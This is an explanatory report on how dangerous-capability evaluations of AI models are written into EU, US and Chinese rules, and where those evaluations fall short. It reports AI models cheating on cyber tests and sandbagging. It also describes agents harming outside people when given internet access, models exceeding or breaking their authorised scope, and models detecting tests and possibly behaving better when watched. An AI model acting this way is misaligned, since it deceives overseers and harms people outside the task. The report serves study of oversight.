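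When the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, there was no standardised protocol for evaluating most of the dangerous capabilities. The Commission filled this gap in July 2025 with a voluntary Code of Practice drafted by independent experts. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

That chapter covers four main risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attacks; loss of human control over a model; and harmful manipulation of people. For each of them a signatory works through the same steps:

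1. It defines levels of risk in advance, mostly in terms of what a model can do, and decides which levels it would accept.
2. It evaluates the model and estimates the risk from the results and other evidence.
3. It compares the estimate with its levels, leaving a margin for error.
4. If the risk is unacceptable, it adds safeguards, restricts the model or holds back the release.
5. It sends the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a report with its results and reasoning.

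The code sets quality rules for the second step but does not prescribe a protocol. Evaluations must have internal validity (the result reflects the model rather than a flaw in the test), external validity (the result holds outside the test, much like representativeness) and reproducibility. Elicitation must at least match what a realistic attacker could manage. These requirements are sensible, but two competent teams could meet them all with different tests and get different answers, which the American judges in *Chrysler* would not have called objective.

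The AI Act itself does not require outside evaluators, as the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, points out in *Toward a Federal Framework*, its comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes. The code does, unless the model is at least as safe as one the signatory has already assessed, or the signatory searched properly and found nobody qualified. The second exception may be unavoidable in a young field, but it removes the requirement where outside scrutiny is hardest to get.

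Under Article 55, providers can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists. Following that standard would then give them a presumption of conformity, as far as the standard covers their duties. A standard that covered only evaluation methods would create a presumption that the provider had tested properly, but the provider would still have to deal with any dangerous ability the tests found. At the Commission's average of six years per standard, a detailed protocol could be out of date by the time it was listed. A provider that follows neither the code nor a standard has to convince the Commission that its own approach is adequate.

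The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, though models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. It can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and order the provider to restrict or withdraw it. Repeating the official test never exposed Volkswagen's software, so the most important of these powers is the power to run tests that the provider did not choose.

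### American states: keeping a published promise

Three states have enacted laws on the most powerful AI models. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. All three focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

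In California, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a *framework* explaining how it decides whether a model has a capability that could cause a catastrophe, what it does about the risk, and whether it uses outside assessors. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The developer must follow its framework and, when it releases a model, publish a summary of its assessments.

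Suppose one company's framework promises to hold back any model that completes the network attack above in at least five of ten attempts, and another company sets its limit at nine. Each tests a model that succeeds six times. Only the first company would break the law by releasing its model. It could raise its limit to seven, as long as it published the change and its reasons within 30 days.

So California punishes broken promises and false statements rather than dangerous test results. This still helps, because a company cannot quietly drop a commitment when a competitor releases a better model, and outsiders can compare frameworks. Arconic's selective use of fire tests would have carried more legal risk under a law that penalised misleading statements about them. But the law is weaker against a company whose framework makes few commitments.

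The first version of New York's bill required developers to use outside evaluators or auditors, but according to CSIS, the requirement was removed before the governor signed it. California legislators added a similar requirement to their bill in July 2025 and removed it from the final text. Developers in both states only have to disclose whether they used outside evaluators or auditors. Illinois kept the requirement, and from 2028 large developers there must have an independent audit every year. An audit doesn't have to include new tests of the model, and an auditor can confirm that a company ran the evaluations it promised without assessing their quality.

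The penalties are also small for companies of this size. The state laws cap them at between $1 million and $3 million, according to *A view from DC*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Much will depend on how officials apply the laws. In the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi et al. (2026) expect California's choices to influence AI governance well beyond the state.

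### The FRONTIER Act

No federal statute yet requires these evaluations. In June 2026 the Trump administration created a voluntary scheme that lets companies give the government access to models before release. CSIS reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI.

The most developed proposal for a compulsory system is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), numbered H.R. 9925. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and four others, and the House sent it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Its duties grow with the size of the developer:

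| Tier | Size over the previous 36 months | Main duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any size, with at least one model above 10²⁶ operations | A public report on each new frontier model, and reports of critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | A published framework, a yearly audit and federal registration |
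| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

As in California, the developer would choose the thresholds in its framework, but a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days. An auditor would check each year whether the developer had followed its framework. The developer would choose and pay the auditor, as car makers do with technical services in Europe, but the developer and auditor could not own stakes in each other, and the fee could not depend on the findings.

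The licensed verifier, or *independent verification organisation*, would have the harder job of judging whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. The bill does not specify how. An organisation applying for a licence would propose its own benchmarks and methods, and the Under Secretary would decide whether they were adequate. Competing verifiers could try different methods, which may be wise while nobody knows which work best. But the developer would choose the verifier, and a lenient one might attract more customers.

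Several clauses guard against problems familiar from other industries:

- The verifier must report at least every six months, and must send each report to the government and the developer at the same time. A developer could not bury a bad result, as Arconic did.
- The report must describe any limits on what the verifier could see.
- The assessment covers models that the developer uses only internally, as well as those it sells.
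- The Under Secretary must revoke a licence if new technology makes the verifier's methods obsolete. Few product-safety laws deal with lock-in so directly.
- A verifier also loses its licence if models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the fault and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

The verifier's standard is much less precise than a crash-test limit. Safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. The FDA weighs drugs in a similar way. Suppose a model should bring $10 billion in benefits and has a 1 percent chance of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, so the arithmetic favours release, although many people would refuse that gamble. The larger difficulty is estimating the 1 percent. Researchers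 can count deaths among thousands of patients in a drug trial, but a dangerous-capability evaluation shows what a model can do in a test, and a verifier would have to guess how often someone would use that ability to cause a disaster.

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) raised a related objection to OpenAI's proposed federal blueprint, arguing that the blueprint's severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits rely on methods that "do not yet exist". The same criticism applies to the FRONTIER Act, although the bill does not require the largest developers to hire a verifier until one year after the government has licensed one that has room for clients.

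A bad evaluation would not stop a release by itself. *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes a separate section that would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model after finding in writing that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A verifier that concluded that a model posed such a risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary. A provisional order, which would need only a preliminary finding, would last 45 days and a final order 90 days, renewable on a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Defying an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime.

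This would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a model on those grounds, which would be a significant change. On 12 June 2026 the government used an export-control directive to block foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models, CSIS notes, without any law that defined a dangerous test result. The bill would require written reasons and a hearing, but it leaves the meaning of "imminent" to the Secretary's judgment and doesn't tie it to a particular score.

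The bill would also stop states from imposing their own duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. Trahan's office says it has the California, New York and Illinois laws in mind, so the bill would displace the only American laws of this kind. In exchange, breaking the transparency or verification rules would carry fines of up to $1 million per violation for each day it continues.

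According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the July bill grew out of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, which protected whistleblowers and included a three-year limit on state laws. The July bill has no whistleblower provision. This is a serious omission, because an employee is often the only person outside management who knows that a test was rigged, as at Daihatsu.

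The details above come from the July bill. Targeted News Service reported that Trahan published a summary of an updated version on 19 November and promised the full text later.

### A rival draft in the House

On the same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. It too would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with outside checks, civil penalties and an emergency power over dangerous models. It differs most in leaving states such as California and Utah free to demand more. In Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling". The sponsors followed the outline with a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. The draft invites comments and has no legal force.

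If federal law sets only a floor, states can add requirements. One state can then try a stricter evaluation and the others can see whether it works, much as California did with stricter car emissions standards. Developers would then face several sets of rules for one model. A single federal rule that states cannot exceed, known as a ceiling, avoids that, but if its evaluations prove weak, no state can show what a better one looks like.

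### China: exact numbers for a different question

China has the kind of numerical test that Western AI laws lack. The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025, sets basic security requirements for generative AI services. Most of its figures come from a technical document of 2024. Providers must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks, plus two banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the service should refuse and one of questions it should answer. The main checks are:

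| What the tester checks | Smallest sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, screened by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the service should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the service should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

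The tests in the last two rows work well together, because a service that refused everything would pass the first but fail the second. Few of the physical tests in earlier decades had such a simple defence against gaming. But the provider writes its own question banks and may do its own testing, so it can prepare for the exact questions. Officials limit this by putting their own questions to models during registration, as the Financial Times reported in 2024.

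The "T" in the standard's name means it is recommended, not compulsory. But Chinese rules from 2023 require a security assessment and registration for services offered to the public that could influence public opinion, and providers use the standard to show that they qualify. It therefore works much like a European harmonised standard.

The 31 risks include incitement against the state, discrimination, breaches of privacy and theft of trade secrets. They mostly concern what a service says. A model could score 100 percent and still be able to break into a company's network, because the test doesn't include that task. China's standard shows that a government can write a precise test for AI and tie permission to operate to it. The standard is much less useful for measuring dangerous capabilities, which requires finding the best a model can do rather than counting unacceptable answers.

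### Compute as a proxy for danger

The Western duties apply only to models that lawmakers consider powerful enough to need evaluating. Lawmakers identify these mainly by *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. (CSIS mistakenly describes the unit as operations per second, which measures speed.) The EU presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, while the American measures set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶.

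Compute has real advantages as a filter. A developer can estimate it before training starts, so it knows early whether the law will apply, and no one has to test the model first. Engineers commonly multiply the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model, by the number of word fragments in the training text and then by six. For a model with 500 billion parameters trained on 30 trillion fragments:

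6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁵

This is just under the American threshold. Suppose the developer then spends another 2 × 10²⁵ operations on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. The total is now 1.1 × 10²⁶, so the law applies only if it counts the second stage. California's law and the FRONTIER Act both count the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other major modification by the developer. The EU's guidance also counts the compute used to generate artificial training data.

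None of these legal definitions counts the compute a model uses after training to answer questions. A model may solve problems in an hour of reasoning that it can't solve in a minute, even though its training compute is the same. The American definitions also don't mention the compute behind a larger model whose answers a developer uses to train a smaller one, so the smaller model can gain much of the larger one's ability with a fraction of the counted compute.

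A very capable model can therefore fall below the American compute threshold. A model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations in all, including reinforcement learning and other later training, would not be a "frontier model" under California's law or the FRONTIER Act, even if it were its developer's best model.

A developer with no model above the bill's compute threshold would owe nothing under the bill, even with $5 billion in revenue and the most capable model in the world. Training even one model above the threshold would make it a frontier developer, and its size could then bring the heavier duties. But the published framework has to cover only *frontier* models, and only they need a report at release. Companies may still choose to evaluate models below the threshold. The European threshold is ten times lower and would cover a model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations.

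The EU can also correct errors in the proxy. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it is capable enough, and the provider of a model above it can argue that the model poses no systemic risk. A low threshold with exceptions makes sense for a filter, because testing a harmless model unnecessarily is much less serious than leaving out a dangerous one, which the law would then not require anyone to test.

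The FRONTIER Act would make its compute threshold harder to correct, because the Under Secretary could raise it but not lower it. The bill requires the Under Secretary to review the figure at least every two years and to consider advances in efficiency, but such advances would call for a lower threshold. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, one that took 10²⁶ operations would need only about 1.1 × 10²⁵ two years later, and a threshold meant to catch it would have to fall.

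## What AI evaluations measure and how they can mislead

The value of a legal duty to evaluate AI models depends on how good the evaluations are. Evaluation results from 2025 and 2026 have many of the same faults as tests of cars and medicines. They also raise new problems, because a model's abilities depend on how people run it, and it may detect a test without being programmed to.

### One model, two scores

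ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced it in March, people could solve every game and the leading AI models scored under 1 percent. The games don't measure danger, but they illustrate how much a score can depend on the protocol.

To play, a model needs a *harness*, the software that shows it each screen, carries out its moves and controls what it can remember. In the foundation's standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. An adapted harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarises long histories, using features the developer built for its own products. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent with the standard harness. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) notes that it scored 100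 percent only with the adapted one.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives fuller results for the previous model:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The amount of reasoning greatly affected the model's performance with the standard harness but hardly mattered with the adapted one. With the standard harness, though, the model did better with no reasoning than with a little. The best adapted run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 against $26,000.

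Both scores are legitimate because the standard harness compares models from different companies under the same conditions, while the adapted one measures what a model can do with its developer's own tools. Scores mislead when people quote them without naming the harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised OpenAI for basing grand claims on the higher figure.

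If a law set a limit of 80 percent on ARC-AGI-3 without specifying a harness, GPT-6.2 Astra would fall above or below the limit depending on which harness was used. A regulator could prescribe one harness, much as NHTSA eventually standardized the design of the crash dummy. But that would be a poor choice for a test of dangerous abilities, because an attacker could use a better harness than the official one.

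### Why a low score may mean little effort

In July 2026, OpenAI's staff were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved long-standing problems in mathematics, scored only 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced much of the failure to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead of deleting its oldest part, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. The Decoder reported ARC Prize's reply that leaving out such company-specific settings kept comparisons fair.

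Both runs used the same model and differed only in how the testers elicited its abilities. A low score can mean that the model lacks an ability or that the testers failed to bring it out, and readers can't tell which from the score alone.

Test results also depend on how much computing power a model may use on a task, which evaluators usually cap. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests advanced models, reports in a summary of its research that raising these caps changes which tasks models can solve and how fast AI seems to be improving.

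The number of attempts has a similar effect. Suppose a model has a 5 percent chance of completing an attack each time it tries. It will fail ten times in a row about 60 percent of the time, and the evaluators may conclude that it can't do the task. An attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 99 percent chance of at least one success. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, ten straight failures rule out only success rates above 26 percent.

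High scores can also mislead. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that exploits a flaw in the test gets credit for a skill it may not have used, although the ability to find such a flaw is also somewhat concerning in a hacking test.

### A hardened network with nobody watching

AISI tests hacking on *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks that a model attacks without human help. Its hardest range, Zero Energy, imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike earlier ranges, it contained no weak route for the model to find. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to see whether a model could find and exploit its own route through a network whose design had been reviewed for security by experts.

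Two of the three models did so in every completed run, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December. The times and costs below come from Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*:

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
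| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Some test conditions made the attack easier than a real one. The network had automated defences, but no security team investigated alerts or shut the intruder out. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. The models had no passwords, but started roughly where an attacker would be after getting a foothold. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes other conditions that could have made the attack easier or harder. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so there was less to search but there were fewer ways in. The models had no internet access, which probably made their task harder.

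AISI also switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such requests. This is the right choice for measuring ability, since a criminal might steal a model or find a way around its safeguards. But the result doesn't show what an ordinary customer can get the public version to do.

So the test is strong evidence that these models can find their own way through a well-designed network once they have a foothold inside it. It provides little evidence about whether they could break in from outside, and none about whether they could stay hidden from people looking for them. In the next version, AISI plans to test starting inside the network and starting outside it separately.

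Europe's old driving cycle nearly always made cars look better than they were on the road. But the unrealistic features of Zero Energy bias results in both directions, so a single conformity factor cannot correct for them.

Evaluators can make tests more realistic by using real products. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that evaluates models for developers, describes a test in which models looked for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14 percent of the easy challenges, 15 percent of the medium ones and 17 percent of the hard ones. GPT-6 Astra solved 63, 30 and 39 percent, respectively. Neither model solved any in the top tier. Both did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, which suggests that human ideas of difficulty are a rough guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model.

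Realism can also make an AI evaluation dangerous to people outside the laboratory, a risk that car crash tests don't pose. In an earlier cyber evaluation, AISI gave AI agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. In a few runs, the agents used it to act against real people outside the test. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest tests, restricted internet access and began monitoring runs as they happened.

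### Tests that wear out in months

IIHS's moderate overlap crash test took more than a decade to become so easy that it no longer separated good cars from bad ones. AI tests reach this point, which researchers call *saturation*, much faster. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing its Zero Energy test, and models solved it the first time the institute used it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims that this single model saturated three other tests, including ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark on which it scored 100 percent.

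In November 2025 AISI estimated that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported that two later models had exceeded that pace. If a test takes five months to build, capability grows by about half in that time at the first rate and roughly doubles at the second. Evaluators therefore have to design tests for models that don't exist yet.

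A crash test that every car passes has at least helped make cars safer. But once every new model solves a dangerous-capability test, developers can no longer use it to show that a model lacks the capability. The test still shows that a model has reached a certain level, but not how far beyond that level it can go. The developer then has to argue that its safeguards will hold, which requires different evidence.

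### Questions about biology and work in a laboratory

Many tests of biological danger are sets of questions. The Virology Capabilities Test, published in April 2025, has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Virologists with internet access averaged 22 percent on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3, a leading model at the time, scored 44 percent.

These scores are surrogates, like tumour size in a cancer trial. The harm would come from people doing laboratory work, and a model that answers questions well may or may not help them do it. An *uplift trial* tests this more directly by comparing how people perform with and without a model's help.

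The research organisation Active Site ran a trial between June and August 2025 and published it in 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. It randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models or only the internet while they attempted harmless laboratory tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the investigators did not know who was in which group.

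Four of the 77 people with AI completed the whole sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. So few people finished that this main comparison could detect only a very large effect. On one task, growing cells, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the other group, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. When the tasks were pooled, AI raised the chance of success on a typical task by an estimated factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore found no clear benefit, but it could not rule out that AI more than doubled a novice's chances.

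In May 2025, Anthropic published a trial of its Claude Opus 4 model that had a very different result. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, and those with Claude Opus 4 scored 63 percent. The groups were small, with about ten people or fewer in each, but the gap was large enough to be one of Anthropic's reasons for releasing the model with stronger safeguards.

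Models appear to help more with plans than with laboratory work, but the two trials used different people and models, so the difference may not come entirely from what each trial measured. Novices may also have used the models badly, so the laboratory result may partly reflect a failure to draw out what the models can do.

Nobody can ethically continue an uplift trial until the harm itself occurs, so even the laboratory trial used a proxy. Its results also became outdated quickly, because AI developers have replaced the models of mid-2025 several times, whereas encainide did not change during its trial.

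### The assumptions behind a reassuring result

Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart set out what an evaluator must assume in *Declare and Justify* (2024), an early paper on basing regulation on evaluations. To conclude from a test that an existing model is not dangerous, evaluators have to believe three things:

1. They have thought of every important way in which the model could cause a catastrophe.
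2. A model that fails the test tasks would also fail at the dangerous ones.
3. They have brought out the model's abilities as well as an attacker could.

Forecasts about future models need further assumptions, for example that a milder ability will appear first and give people enough warning to act. Barnett and Thiergart wanted the law to require developers to state and justify such assumptions, and to halt development if they could not.

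The third assumption has held up worst since then, because a harness or a larger computing budget can change a score so much. In the laboratory trial, models that did well on questions gave little measurable help at the bench. This is the opposite of the error that would refute the second assumption. Relying on the questions alone would have led to unnecessary caution, which has drawbacks but is less dangerous than false reassurance.

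The cyber results cast doubt on whether evaluations give early warning. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every run on Zero Energy, but GPT-6 Astra, released in September, solved every run it completed. A regulator waiting for a model to solve a few runs would have had no warning from this range, although Thesis9 notes AISI's view that the older model might have succeeded with more time or different prompts. No test can establish the first assumption, that evaluators have thought of everything. AISI, whose staff specialise in such risks, did not foresee what its own agents would do with internet access.

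### Models that suspect a test

An *alignment evaluation* measures what a model tends to do when it has a chance to break the rules, rather than what it is able to do. The results depend heavily on the scenario. OpenAI tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond their authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. In September 2026, however, AISI found that in its own simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks through the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both results can be right, but a regulator who saw only one would form a very different impression of the model depending on which one it was.

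A model's suspicion that it is being tested also complicates these tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases.

That figure measures awareness and is easy to overinterpret, because a model can consider that it might be being tested without concluding that it is. The figure also needs a comparison with ordinary use. If the model raised the same suspicion in 90 percent of real tasks, the suspicion would hardly distinguish tests from real use. If it did so in 5 percent, the suspicion would be a reliable signal that the model could in principle act on.

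A model that recognises a test may not act on that recognition. Researchers can check by weakening the signs of a test and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes. In 2025 Anthropic suppressed internal signals associated with test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and some of these changes made misbehaviour more common. Test awareness can therefore affect results, but evaluators have to measure the size of the effect for each model. Researchers have also shown that some models can deliberately underperform on capability tests, and that evaluators cannot always detect this.

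Volkswagen's staff had software written to recognise the test, but an AI model could come to behave differently in tests without its developer intending it. Developers train models on huge numbers of artificial tasks and reward good behaviour in them. A model could learn from this to behave well when a task looks artificial, and less well when it does not. Investigators would find no stored test profile and perhaps no incriminating emails. A rule based on a design's effect, like the American ban on defeat devices, could cover this tendency, but a rule that required an intention to behave differently in tests, like the English judge's definition, probably would not.

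### What testing from outside cannot settle

A tester with *black-box* access can give a model inputs and see its outputs but can't examine its internal workings. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) proves that such testing must sometimes fail. The theorem concerns a model that behaves dangerously only in certain contexts, which are rare in tests and more common in real use. It uses four quantities:

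- m is the number of tests.
- ε is the chance that any one test contains the trigger.
- δ is the chance that a real use contains it.
- L is the extra harm when the trigger is present.

If m × ε is small, most testers will never encounter the trigger. They will get the same results from the dangerous model as from a safe one, so no statistical method can distinguish the two. For randomly drawn tests, the average error in estimating the harm is at least (5/24) × δ × L for at least one of the two models.

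Suppose the trigger appears in one test in 10,000 but in one real use in ten, and that the harm L is 100. A tester who runs 1,000 tests has a 90 percent chance of missing the trigger. The safe model causes an average harm of 0 and the dangerous one 10, and the tester's estimate of that harm must be off by at least 2.1 on average for one of the two models. With 100,000 tests, the chance of missing the trigger falls to about one in 22,000, and the 2.1 bound no longer applies.

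If the tester chooses each question in light of earlier answers, the proven minimum in this example is much lower, at 7εL/32, or about 0.002. A further result is more pessimistic but needs a stronger assumption from cryptography, that the trigger works like a secret key. A tester with realistic computing power but without the key then can't distinguish the safe model from the dangerous one.

These worst-case results show that a model could hide a danger in this way, but they don't show that any existing model does. In practice, they help identify when a clean test record means little, which is when the tests are few and differ from real use in a way that affects the model's behavior.

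The same paper finds that *white-box* access, which lets the tester examine the model's internal activity, overcomes these barriers. The tester needs a *probe*, a tool that uses this activity to detect whether the model is in its dangerous state. The number of samples needed grows with 18/(γ²ε_R²), where γ measures the quality of the probe and ε_R is the acceptable error. With γ at 0.8, an error of 0.05 and 95 percent confidence, the full formula gives about 62,000 samples. Testing that many is feasible, but someone must first build a good probe for a danger they may not have thought of.

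### What evaluations have found, and what access adds

Much of this criticism applies only when evaluators conclude that a model is safe. They need far fewer assumptions to show that a danger exists. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy twelve times, and this remains true even if AISI overlooked many other threats.

Developers have acted on such findings. In August 2026, before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model can reach that level by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal. OpenAI responded by expanding its testing of safeguards. It later released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter limits on risky cybersecurity help and vetted customers who wanted broader access, according to Thesis9. The evaluation changed how OpenAI released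 a powerful product, although the company had set the threshold and chosen the response itself.

Monitoring a model in use provides evidence that tests do not, because customers use it in contexts the tests left out. But monitoring can catch a hidden danger only after it has appeared, and AISI reports that several properties that make AI systems easy to monitor are weakening.

Outside reviewers can also ask to see what the developer knows. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a trial in which METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, assessed the risk from misaligned AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with the companies' cooperation. METR (2026) also reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4.6 model.

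In October 2026 METR published a review of a later report in which Anthropic judged that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. That makes the conclusion fragile, since abilities are growing quickly. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. It had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, which led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

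## Choices in writing AI evaluations into law

Danger is easier to prove than safety, so legislators have to decide separately whether a bad test result is enough to stop a release and whether a good one is enough to allow it. Four legal designs lead to different answers, mainly because each gives the final decision to a different party.

### Four legal designs

Under a *fixed protocol*, the legislature writes the test and its threshold into the statute. Under a *revisable protocol*, the statute sets a goal, such as preventing catastrophic misuse, and an agency writes and updates the test. A *duty of care* requires developers to take reasonable precautions, and a court or official judges each case on its facts. In a *framework audit*, the developer writes its own safety rules, and an auditor checks whether the developer followed them.

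| Design | Who decides that a model is safe enough | How to contest the decision | Historical failure it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed protocol | The legislature, in advance | Show that the tester departed from the protocol, or lobby for a new law | Lock-in, as with the US city driving cycle |
| Revisable protocol | An agency | Comment on the draft rule, then go to court | Years of delay, as after *Chrysler*, or a loosened limit, as with Europe's conformity factors |
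| Duty of care | A court or official | Argue the facts in court, usually with expert witnesses | Too little checking beforehand, as with New Zealand's leaking homes |
| Framework audit | The developer | Show that the developer broke its own rules | A narrow certificate that everyone trusts, as with the panels on Grenfell Tower |

A fixed protocol prevents officials from quietly relaxing the rules, but it also prevents them from correcting mistakes. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 proposal for a compulsory federal evaluation programme for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Secretary of Energy could propose another definition of the models covered, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. A test written into a statute would be just as hard to change and would become outdated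 even faster. For example, models solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking range the first time the institute used it.

An agency can replace a test sooner than a legislature can, but the companies it regulates often know more about the technology than it does. The Institute for Security and Technology, in its June 2026 commentary on OpenAI's proposed federal framework, warns that this exposes the agency to constant influence. Public consultation on each rule change offers some protection, but it slows revision, and speed is the main reason to prefer a protocol the agency can revise.

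A developer cannot satisfy a duty of care just by passing one test, which makes the duty harder to game. But developers don't know in advance how much care is enough, so they and the officials who supervise them may settle on a convenient proxy. English building law imposed a general duty to resist the spread of fire, but in practice much of the industry relied on Class 0.

Framework audits use the developer's knowledge of its own models, and the developer can revise its framework as quickly as the models change. But an auditor can approve a company that promised very little.

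### A danger the listed test misses

Suppose the official biology test consists of 300 written questions, and a model passes by scoring below the level that the law treats as dangerous. An outside evaluator then connects the model to a camera in a laboratory and finds that the model is very good at spotting and correcting a beginner's mistakes, which the written questions could not reveal. The evaluator considers this a serious danger, and the developer plans to release the model in two weeks.

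If the law fixes the test protocol, the release is lawful. The evaluator can warn the developer or the public, but the government can intervene only under some other legal power, and only the legislature can add a camera test.

The agency itself can add the test if the protocol is revisable. If the agency has to consult first, the new test will probably be ready in time for the developer's next model but not for this one. The statute could let it issue a temporary rule at once and consult afterwards.

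Under a duty of care, the evaluator's finding puts the developer at serious legal risk, because the developer can no longer claim ignorance. However, a court normally hears such a case only after someone has been hurt. The duty could also discourage developers from hiring thorough evaluators, whose findings can later be used to prove negligence. To prevent this, the law would also have to treat failing to look for dangers as a breach.

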